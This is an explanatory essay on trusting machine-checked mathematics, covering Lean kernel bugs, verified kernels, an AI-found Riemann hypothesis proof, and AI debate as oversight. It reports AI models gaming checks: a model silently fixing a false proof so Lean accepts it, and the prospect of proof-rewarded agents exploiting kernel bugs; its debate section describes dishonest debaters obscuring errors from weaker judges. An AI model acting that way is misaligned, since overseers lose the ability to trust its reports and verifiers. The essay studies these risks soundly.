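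Kumar's proof passed both checkers because of two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. Nanoda did inspect that part, but the older version used on the proof lacked a different check and so wrongly accepted a certain kind of expression. The proof had that kind of expression in the part the official kernel did not check. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before anyone reported the official kernel's, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof.

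Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested instead that AI models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

These two kernels were independent in the ordinary sense, since neither repeated the other's mistake. This protects strongly against accidental errors. To take invented figures, if each kernel accepted one false proof in 1,000 and their faults were unrelated, both would accept only one in a million. But this calculation does not apply when someone searches for a false proof that both kernels will accept. They need to find only one combination of faults that works, and AI has made searching easy.

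A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official one because its author had copied that part of the design, so adding it to the check would not have helped.

### Paulson's objection to large kernels

Lawrence Paulson argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that the incident reflected a more basic problem with Lean. His main complaint is that Lean's kernel does too much. Paulson created Isabelle, a rival proof assistant. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but thinks it has had far fewer than some other systems.

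The faulty check belonged to the part of the kernel that handles inductive definitions, which list all the ways to build an object. A natural number, for instance, is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. More complicated definitions can describe a tree whose branches are lists of trees. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for all these definitions. Isabelle derives the rules from a few simple axioms and checks each derivation like any other proof, so a mistake in deriving them cannot lead to a contradiction. Paulson repeats Russell's remark that postulating what we want has the advantages of "theft over honest toil", though he concedes that deriving the rules is laborious.

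He is also sceptical about checking proofs with a second kernel. Lean uses a lot of memory to store each complete proof so that another program can recheck it. Paulson said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the original kernel had missed. He compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first one breaks down, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. Older systems such as Isabelle don't have to keep the whole proof, because they use the programming language itself to make sure that only the kernel's rules can create a theorem.

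In the search for bugs that followed, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean team examine its kernel with an AI system specialised in security, and they found several more programming mistakes. According to de Moura, nanoda caught all of them. These were deliberate tests, and there is no sign that anyone had used the mistakes to publish a false theorem. Even so, the results suggest a current second kernel is useful far more often than Paulson's comparison implies.

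Paulson's argument for small kernels holds up better. De Moura called the Collatz bug an error in the program, not in Lean's logic, and Breitner agrees that the theory always seemed plausible. But Breitner also says that this part of the kernel involves "hairy bookkeeping", which is why Paulson would keep it out. In August Breitner released a tool that builds any of Lean's inductive definitions from five basic ones and proves that the usual rules hold for the result. This is close to what Paulson recommended. One of Breitner's colleagues is now working on simpler kernels.

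Someone choosing a proof assistant who cares most about soundness might reasonably follow Paulson's advice and use HOL Light or HOL4, which have even smaller kernels than Isabelle. That advice is less useful to a reader who already has a proof in Lean and wants to know whether to believe it.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

The Lean team has tried to help such readers by adding more kernels and proving that some of them are sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) announced in October that Lean now comes with four kernels besides the official one. A single command can check a whole project with all of them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) counts 36 checkers in a public collection that the team maintains for comparison.

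The most important of the new kernels is con-leche, which Anthropic's Claude models wrote under Breitner's close supervision. Breitner had first tried to build a checker that would use set theory to justify each step of every proof. It could handle a large part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow. With con-leche, he proved once that the program works, so it doesn't have to produce a new justification each time it runs.

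The proof of con-leche's consistency uses a "model" of Lean's logic, which interprets every type in Lean as a set. Whatever con-leche accepts is true under this interpretation. A contradiction isn't true under any interpretation, so con-leche can never accept a proof of one. This rules out the kind of programming mistake that let the Collatz "disproof" through. Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads and executing roughly 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

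The consistency proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. Few mathematicians will mind, since they already rely on set theory.

A more serious worry is that the official Lean kernel, the program that had the bugs, checked the proof that con-leche is sound. In principle, one of those bugs could have let through a faulty proof. This seems unlikely to have happened by accident, because only code that bypasses Lean's normal input and sends specially constructed definitions straight to the kernel can trigger the known bugs, and ordinary proofs don't do this. Other kernels can also check the proof.

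Errors could also come from the compiler, which turns con-leche's code into something a processor can run, or from the software that supports con-leche while it runs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. Con-ron uses a different compiler, so a proof that passes both kernels is unlikely to have passed because of a compiler bug. This pair is more useful than the official kernel and the old nanoda were, because each program has a proof of its own and any remaining faults would have to be in separate pieces of software.

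When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, mathematicians used con-leche, one of the new kernels, to check it.

### What can still go wrong

The longest proofs are the hardest to check with several kernels, although they are also the hardest for people to read. De Moura says that the current method of passing a proof to another kernel does not work for the largest existing projects. One project, on a theorem in information theory, already has more than 50 million lines, and members of the Lean community have proposed libraries of over a billion. For now, some very long proofs may be checked by fewer kernels than much shorter ones.

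AI systems that can't find a proof might also look for bugs in Lean without being asked. Breitner has not yet seen an agent do this, and he describes the apparent examples as publicity stunts in which someone made the agent look sneaky. That is reassuring about past proofs, but it would be unwise to assume the same of systems that can find kernel bugs and are rewarded for each proof a kernel accepts.

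Checking a proof with more kernels, even carefully verified ones, cannot help if the theorem is misstated. As The Lean Language Reference explains, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. The real conjecture says that every even number *n* greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The misleading version says, in effect, that there are two primes whose sum leaves 0 when *n* is subtracted from it.

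In ordinary arithmetic this is the same question. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean returns 0 when a subtraction would give a negative answer. The primes 3 and 3 add up to 6, and in Lean 6 − 20 = 0, so they pass the test for 20. They also pass for every larger even number, which makes the "theorem" very easy to prove from 6 onwards. Karazoupis submitted his proof to the public version of comparator, and all six of its kernel checks accepted it. This result was correct, since the proof is valid and the statement is true.

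He then tested the pair 3 and 3 on 999,998 even numbers, and it was correct only for 6. Trying the definition on a single larger number would have revealed the problem. Trying small examples is an easy way to test a formal statement without reading the proof, provided its definitions can be computed. This is much harder with 5,600 lines of definitions about finite simple groups, where a useful test needs someone who already knows what the answer should be.

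## What do we know from a proof that nobody has read?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper to explain them. The next day the people behind Lean and Mathlib certified that the code was correct, so the hypothesis is proved, although nobody had read the proof.

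Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function. When the real part of the complex number *s* is greater than 1, this function is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and there is a standard way to extend it to every other *s* except 1. The extended function equals 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis says that all these other points have real part 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. Alpöge's code also proves the same thing for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19.

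### An announcement without a paper

Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, but Alpöge's was more likely than most to be correct, even before anyone checked it, because he is a serious number theorist. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites reporting that Alpöge had guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

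His four-page announcement gave the length of the written versions as more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he said the figure was a joke. Landymore (2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The code filled more than 175,000 files, only one of which contained comments, as Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Volunteers who mapped the code found that the final argument accounts for only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, including whole theories that nobody had added to Mathlib.

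### What the certifiers checked

The certifiers worked through Kevin Buzzard's four questions about AI-written Lean code, starting with whether it states the right theorem. That question was much easier to answer than for the classification of finite simple groups, because the statement was already in Mathlib. The journal article *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it sixteen months before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have written it to suit his proof. Loeffler and Stoll had also proved Dirichlet's well-known theorem about primes in the same project, which would have been difficult if their definitions were badly wrong.

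Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough to read: if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The zeta function is undefined only at 1, but Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a placeholder value at 1 and the statement excludes that point.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof file. Someone wrote Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several kernels accepted the proof. They checked the raw file, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered.

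Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed log of his checks on the day of the release. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also compared more than 8,000 compiled Mathlib files with the official ones and found them identical, which rules out a doctored definition of the zeta function. The independent kernel nanoda accepted the raw file, about 62 gigabytes, in 28 minutes, and the verified kernel con-leche accepted it in just over three.

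Sutherland's log shows that the versions of con-leche and its translation con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof the same evening, and the certifiers' statement the next day lists con-ron among the kernels that had accepted it too.

Anyone who accepts the proof still has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, the set theory behind Lean, and the software and hardware that ran the checks. Claude's involvement at nearly every stage also raises a question about independence. Claude helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo used it too when he separately repeated the main checks. But Claude did not write the official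 kernel or nanoda, and their results do not depend on its judgement. Sutherland also published the files, so anyone with a large enough computer can run the kernels without Claude.

The code's length turned out to have little to do with the theorem's difficulty. Volunteers could remove only about 8% of the code by deleting unused parts, and their shortened version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, and a more readable edition in 300,000. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the 76,000-line version passed all six kernel checks. An ordinary computer can compile it in an hour or two if Mathlib is already installed.

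Jay estimated that the short version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. But he based this on a figure of 250,000 pages, which Alpöge later called a joke. With 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because compact code probably contains more in each line, but a human-readable proof now seems possible.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, with and without Lean

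Mathematicians learned something new about the Riemann hypothesis from the formal proof, but not about Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic's formal proof, which is nearly as long. Specialists had accepted a human proof of that theorem three decades earlier. Buzzard wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing". He was already 99.9% sure of the theorem, and said most number theorists were 100% sure.

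Buzzard had reason to be disappointed, since he has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize a proof of the theorem, and Anthropic did it in 11 days. But he was excited about what the result means for other theorems. If an AI system can formalize thousands of pages of published mathematics this quickly, it can also check parts of the literature that specialists trust less. Papers in his field sometimes assume results that are "known to the experts", and formalization would reveal exactly what those assumptions are. He has particular doubts about the Langlands program, a large body of work connecting number theory with other fields.

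Buzzard also promised his funders a document that would let people explore the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will produce one. The company's code follows a 1995 exposition, while Buzzard is formalizing a newer argument.

A formal proof of a theorem does not necessarily verify the papers it draws on, even when it follows them. Two days after Buzzard's post, *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compared selected parts of the code with the published results. Asher had one AI agent look for differences and a second check its report against both the paper and the code. The overall strategy was the same. It starts from a supposed counterexample, builds an elliptic curve from it (the "Frey curve"), and shows that the curve would have to be "modular", which leads to a contradiction.

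Many of the steps differed in detail, though. The 1995 exposition defines a modular curve by its geometry, for instance as a curve with a certain map onto it from a standard curve. In the Lean code, a curve is modular if numbers obtained by counting its points match the coefficients of a function called a modular form. Mathematicians know that these definitions are equivalent, but Asher's audit found no proof of this in the code. Some other results in the code covered only Frey curves, while the papers prove them for more curves.

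None of the differences turned out to be an error in the papers or the code. The audit covered only selected results, and two AI agents may share blind spots, so this is modest evidence. The formal proof fully supports Fermat's Last Theorem but supports some of the famous theorems behind it only in a restricted form, which matters more for later users. Someone who wants to cite the geometric version of modularity must still rely on the literature or prove the connection in Lean.

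### When the paper and the code differ

A Lean proof may not follow the written proof it is based on, and this problem is more serious when the written proof is new and few people have checked it. An AI system that has to turn a written proof into Lean succeeds once Lean accepts the result, even if the result departs from the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

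Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with a school-level example. The claim is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factored the expression as

(*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)²,

and asked for the same argument in Lean. The correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model silently used the correct one, and Lean accepted the proof. A reader who knew only that the proof "was checked in Lean" would have believed a wrong argument.

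Bastounis and colleagues then looked at OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In September the company published a paper and Lean code showing that a solution can "blow up", meaning that it stops being smooth after a finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared two estimates in the paper with the closest results they could find in the code. The first estimate bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution to an auxiliary equation. The paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, but the code needs *m* + 5, so the code proves less than the paper claims. For the second estimate, which concerns pressure, the code uses a different method and gives a bound that is hard to compare with the paper's.

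These mismatches are real, but they don't show that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about its correctness. In the first case, the paper's estimate looks fine. It depends on a sum over a two-dimensional grid whose terms shrink like the inverse cube of the distance from the centre, and such a sum is finite. The code takes a cruder route and still proves the final theorem, so the theorem doesn't need the sharper estimate. Bastounis and colleagues are still right that the paper needs the same refereeing as any other, even though the Lean code establishes that the solution blows up.

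In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations. It had used other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined one of the books. Meta had reported success on 56% of the book's target statements, but he could not find one without a fatal error.

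Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general theorem, which says much less about ordinary papers than these examples do. They imagine a textbook with a list of equations numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, in which *n* is the number of the first equation that has no solution in natural numbers. The book sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that

(*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

The remark is trivial if *n* exists and meaningless if every equation has a solution. No algorithm can decide in every case which is true. Even a device that could solve the halting problem, determining whether any given program will ever stop, would not be enough. They conclude from this example and harder versions of it that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem.

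A human translator could not solve this problem in every case either. In practice, an author who defines the first equation without a solution is supposed to prove that such an equation exists, and a translator can ask for the proof if it is missing. The theorem shows that no translator can be perfect for every possible text, but not how often AI systems mistranslate normal ones. The example still points to a practical danger. Lean's standard command for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so a careless translation would compile even if *n* did not exist.

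Alpöge's proof avoided this problem at first because there was no paper for the code to contradict. The problem will return as people write explanations of the proof, because an explanation can be wrong even when the code is valid.

### The four-colour theorem and "Simon says"

Philosophers were arguing about proofs that nobody can read long before Lean existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, which Alfred Kempe had wrongly claimed to prove in 1879. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions and used a computer to show that none of them could occur in a smallest counterexample. The computation took more than 1,000 hours, and no one could repeat it by hand.

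Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, argued that accepting the four-colour theorem changes what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is "surveyable", meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it works. For the four-colour theorem, mathematicians instead have good evidence that a machine carried out certain steps correctly, which Tymoczko thought made it more like an experimental result. He imagined Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon, who first proves many theorems that the others can check. Simon later announces results whose proofs are too long for them to check, and they begin to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko asked how relying on a computer was any different.

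Tyler Burge (1998) argued in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* that someone who relies on a computer can still know a theorem *a priori*, meaning that their justification doesn't rest on experience. People need eyesight to read an ordinary proof and memory to follow a long one, but evidence about their eyes or memory is not their reason for believing the theorem. Burge thought the same could be true of relying on a computer's output. He held that people are entitled to accept an intelligible message that appears to come from a rational source, unless they have a reason to doubt it.

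The last condition makes Burge's view hard to apply to the Riemann proof. Four months earlier, two kernels had accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, so mathematicians had a specific reason for doubt. They repeated the checks on different machines with different software and published the logs, much as experimenters would, which fits Tymoczko's description better. Burge could answer that this evidence only removes the doubt and that the code still provides the justification. Either way, someone deciding whether to believe the theorem needs to know how good the checks were.

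Tymoczko's comparison with Simon fits Claude better than it fits Lean. The Martians have only Simon's record to go on, whereas a reader of Alpöge's code does not have to trust Claude's record. Mathematicians have since formalized the four-colour theorem too. The proof is still unsurveyable, but readers can now trust a proof assistant that mathematicians have tested on many theorems instead of Appel and Haken's programs, which were written for only one.

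### How "digested" is a proof?

The mathematician Terence Tao announced the Riemann proof on his blog together with two other AI-assisted results. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) orders them by how "digested" they are. The first, about the Euler equations for fluids without friction, has a proof that people can read. The second is about the Navier–Stokes equations without an external force. Its paper is readable only in a technical sense, but it has a clear strategy, which is to build an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one exists nearby. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

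The order reflects how well mathematicians understand why the three results are true. It has little to do with how likely they are to be true, because all three come with Lean code.

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) argues that solving a problem requires understanding. It distinguishes a *logical* proof, which a machine can check, from an *intelligible* proof, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. In the past a logical proof was usually intelligible too, because nobody could write a very complicated one without understanding its main ideas. AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible. The paper accepts that formalization makes a result certain, but it calls a result like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem an "answer" and not yet a "solution".

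They also reject the comparison with chess, which suggests that computers have beaten mathematicians as they beat chess players. They argue that mathematicians have always done more than solve problems, and still have concepts to develop, distant subjects to connect, new questions to choose and students to teach. But this may not comfort mathematicians much, since they don't show that AI can't do these things too.

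A later article by De Toffoli and Duede, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, goes further and puts the word "proof" in quotation marks. That is too strong, because knowing that a theorem is true can be useful even if nobody knows why. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers, but he could show that it always works only by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions. Alpöge's code removes the need for that assumption, and a programmer can use the test without understanding the code.

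Their distinction is more persuasive when a result is valuable mainly for its methods. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Simple methods take about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could lower the exponent. In October an internal Anthropic model found a proof that this is false, which undermines many results that relied on the assumption. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (October 2026) simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, lowering the exponent to 1.9992. The new method has little practical use, since it would save only about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, ignoring constant factors. But any larger speed-up will have to come from the ideas in the proof, and at least two experts now understand them well enough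 to improve on the original.

Human experts have also worked through an AI proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which is close to Alpöge's subject. It is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis because it only requires the zeros to stay at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes a mathematician who called the implications "staggering".

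This work has only begun for the Riemann hypothesis itself. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers and two estimates. It proves the estimates from published theorems, but it reduces the main inequality to thirteen other statements and proves none of them outright. Tao expects the process to take some time, though he notes that mathematicians can at least ask Alpöge for help.

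## Can a weaker checker test a stronger claimant?

The kernels that checked the Riemann proof had to process every step, but a checker can sometimes do far less work. If a claim has the right form, a few random tests will expose almost any false version of it, even when the checker could never have found the answer and has no reason to trust the claimant.

### Freivalds' test

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described one of the simplest of these tests in *Probabilistic Machines Can Use Less Running Time* (1977). It checks the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the product *AB* is found by multiplying each number in row *i* of *A* by the matching number in column *j* of *B* and adding the results. Computing every entry this way for tables with *n* rows and *n* columns takes *n*³ multiplications, or a billion when *n*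 is 1,000.

Suppose someone with a fast computer claims that *AB* = *C*, where *A*, *B* and *C* are *n* × *n* tables of numbers. The checker picks a column *r* of random 0s and 1s, works out *Br*, multiplies that by *A*, and compares the result with *Cr*. If the claim is true, the two always agree. One round of this check takes about 3*n*² multiplications, or three million when *n* is 1,000, because the checker only multiplies a table by a single column.

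Take *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* with rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The claimant gives *C* the rows (4, 4) and (10, 9), but the last number should be 8. There are four possible choices of *r*:

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | no |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | yes |

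Half of the choices expose the error, and for larger matrices the share is never less than half. Suppose *C* is wrong by *d* in row *i* and column *j*. In that row, the two sides of the comparison differ by *d* times the *j*th digit of *r*, plus whatever the other errors in the row contribute. If the other digits are fixed, changing the *j*th digit from 0 to 1 changes the difference by *d*, so the difference can't be zero for both values. Each round therefore misses a false claim with probability at most 1/2, and 20 rounds all miss it with probability at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million.

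Passing 20 rounds therefore has a likelihood ratio of more than a million, compared with about 1.4 for a clean report from one of the BMJ's reviewers. Even if only one in a hundred such claims were true, the odds after the test would be better than 10,000 to 1. The calculation doesn't depend on the claimant's honesty or reputation. The only requirement is that the checker choose *r* after the claimant has committed to *C*, because a claimant who knew *r* would be (1, 0) could put all the errors in the second column.

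Reading random lines of an ordinary proof is much less reliable. If one line in 10,000 is wrong, a referee who reads 20 of them at random will miss it 99.8% of the time. Freivalds' test does better because each number in *Cr* adds up many entries of *C*, so a single wrong entry has a good chance of changing the result.

### Interactive proofs

A checker can also question the claimant. *Proofs That Yield Nothing but Their Validity* (1991), by Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson, gives a way to do this for claims about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Two graphs are "isomorphic" if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, but no renaming turns one into the other. This is easy to see with six points. With thousands, it may be very hard, and proving that no renaming works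 is awkward because there are so many to rule out.

Suppose a claimant says that two large graphs are not isomorphic. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, renames its points at random and shows the claimant the scrambled graph. The claimant has to say which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a claimant with enough computing power can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the scrambled graph could equally have come from either, and the claimant can only guess. A false claimant survives 20 rounds less than one time in a million, so the checker can test the claim without ever comparing the graphs.

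Computer scientists call this an *interactive proof*. IP is the set of questions whose answers an untrusted claimant can prove to a checker who has random numbers and limited time. PSPACE is the set of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomically long time. Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved in *IP = PSPACE* (1992) that these sets are the same. A checker with a laptop could therefore in principle verify answers that would take the claimant longer than the age of the universe to compute.

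The method turns the claim into a statement about polynomials, expressions such as *x*² or 3*x* − 2. Two different polynomials agree at only a few values. These two agree only when *x* is 1 or 2, so comparing them at a random whole number between 1 and a million would almost certainly reveal the difference. The claimant makes a series of claims about polynomials, each simpler than the one before, and the checker picks a random value at every stage. If the first claim is false, the claimant almost certainly has to keep defending false claims until one is simple enough for the checker to test directly.

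PSPACE includes some claims that a proof does not exist. If Mochizuki's critics had a formal statement of his disputed step, a claimant with enough computing power could convince them that the step has no Lean proof shorter than a million lines. Nobody has nearly that much computing power, so this doesn't help in practice with the abc dispute.

The *PCP theorem* (short for "probabilistically checkable proof") is closer to what a journal editor would want. Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund and colleagues completed it in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems* (1998), following earlier work by Arora and Shmuel Safra. Under the theorem, anyone who has a formal proof can rewrite it in a longer format that a checker can test by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the statement has no proof of the permitted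 length, anything the claimant writes will fail at least half the time, and the checker can repeat the test to make a false pass less likely. The test works where reading random lines did not because the format spreads any error over a large part of the text.

The rewriting takes a lot of computation, and the claimant must start with a complete formal proof. But related methods, which use cryptography to hold the claimant to one fixed proof, are already in use. Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh applied them to Lean in *zkPi* (2024). Their program produces a short certificate showing that a Lean proof exists without revealing it. With a limit of 4.5 minutes per theorem, it handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in Mathlib. A proof of 17 million lines is far beyond what it can handle, and for now running a kernel is simpler.

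### Easwaran's objection

Michael Rabin turned Gary Miller's test for prime numbers into a random one that doesn't depend on any unproved hypothesis. A number that isn't prime passes each round at most a quarter of the time, so 50 rounds leave a far smaller chance of error than any long written proof has. Mathematicians have still been reluctant to accept random tests like this as proofs, but Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997) that they have no good reason for this reluctance.

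One possible reason, which Kenny Easwaran offered in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), is that mathematicians want proofs to be "transferable", meaning that an expert can become convinced just by considering the steps on the page. A record of Rabin's test lists the numbers tried but doesn't show that they were chosen at random. A dishonest author could have tried thousands of numbers and reported only those that passed. So the reader has to trust the author, which an ordinary proof is supposed to make unnecessary.

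The graph test has this problem in an extreme form. A written record of the test gives no evidence to anyone else, because a checker who knows how each coin landed could make up all the right answers without talking to the claimant. Everyone except the checker must again rely on someone else's word.

Readers who doubt a reported result can often run the test again. Rerunning Freivalds' test takes only the three matrices and some fresh random numbers, and is much faster than reading a long proof. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir also showed how a claimant can replace the checker's random choices with numbers computed from the claim itself by a fixed scrambling formula. Anyone can then recompute those numbers, though the method relies on the formula being hard to manipulate.

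Ordinary proofs don't fully meet Easwaran's standard either. De Toffoli and Duede describe mathematicians' written proofs as "often incomplete, saturated with tacit assumptions and gaps", and dependent on what the community already knows. Easwaran could answer that the right expert can fill these gaps without trusting the author. His objection therefore still holds where a reader can't repeat the test, such as when an interactive proof needs a powerful claimant who will no longer answer questions.

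### Debate

Most disputed claims are not about matrices or graphs, and nobody knows how to turn them into polynomials. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a less exact method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems, each trained to win, argue for different answers before a human judge who knows less than either of them. Irving and his colleagues hoped that it would be harder for one system to lie than for the other to expose the lie.

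Suppose one debater defends a proof of a million steps and another says it is wrong. The defender summarises the proof as ten claims. The opponent picks one to dispute, the defender splits it into ten smaller claims, and so on. After six rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check. The judge never sees the rest of the proof but knows that the opponent had every reason to pick its weakest point. "AI Safety via Debate" (Irving et al., 2018) showed that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could get correct answers to any question in PSPACE. Interactive proofs cover the same set of questions, but they test the claim with random numbers instead of an opponent.

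Researchers have tested how well judges do when the debaters are imperfect. Most of these experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is often assigned the wrong one. Salman Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), had people judge factual claims about COVID-19 on which many already had strong opinions. Debate improved their accuracy by 10% compared with consultancy. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream views and 4.7% for sceptics.

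Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained a model to win debates against copies of itself (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). This made the judge, another model, about four percentage points more accurate. Training a model to be a persuasive consultant did not improve the judge's accuracy.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. For weaker AI models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used similar questions, with people as both debaters and judges. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with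 consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer.

These results are encouraging, but the judges in the story experiments were weaker mainly because they hadn't seen the text, so a debater could often win by quoting the right passage. The reader of a long proof has the whole text but can't follow it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested cases closer to this in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). On questions in mathematics, coding and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model. Debate still beat consultancy, but the results were mixed when compared with letting the judge answer alone. The evidence for debate is therefore weakest for claims that people can't follow even with all the information, which is where they need it most.

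### Errors that nobody can find

Debate can also fail when arguments are long. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (2020), after running debates between people. A dishonest debater can give an argument with so many steps that neither side knows where the mistake is. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to point to the bad step.

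Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. The debater splits the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a divisor. The opponent runs Rabin's test and learns that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal a divisor. To show which of the debater's 1,000 claims is false, the opponent would have to find a range that contains a divisor. Repeating this within smaller and smaller ranges would amount to factoring the number, which is extremely hard. The opponent could show the judge Rabin's test here, but many questions have no such shortcut.

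The judge then has no good rule to follow. If the judge accepts any argument in which nobody has found a mistake, liars will win with long, confusing arguments. If the judge instead rejects any argument whose opponent insists it must contain a mistake, correct long arguments will lose too.

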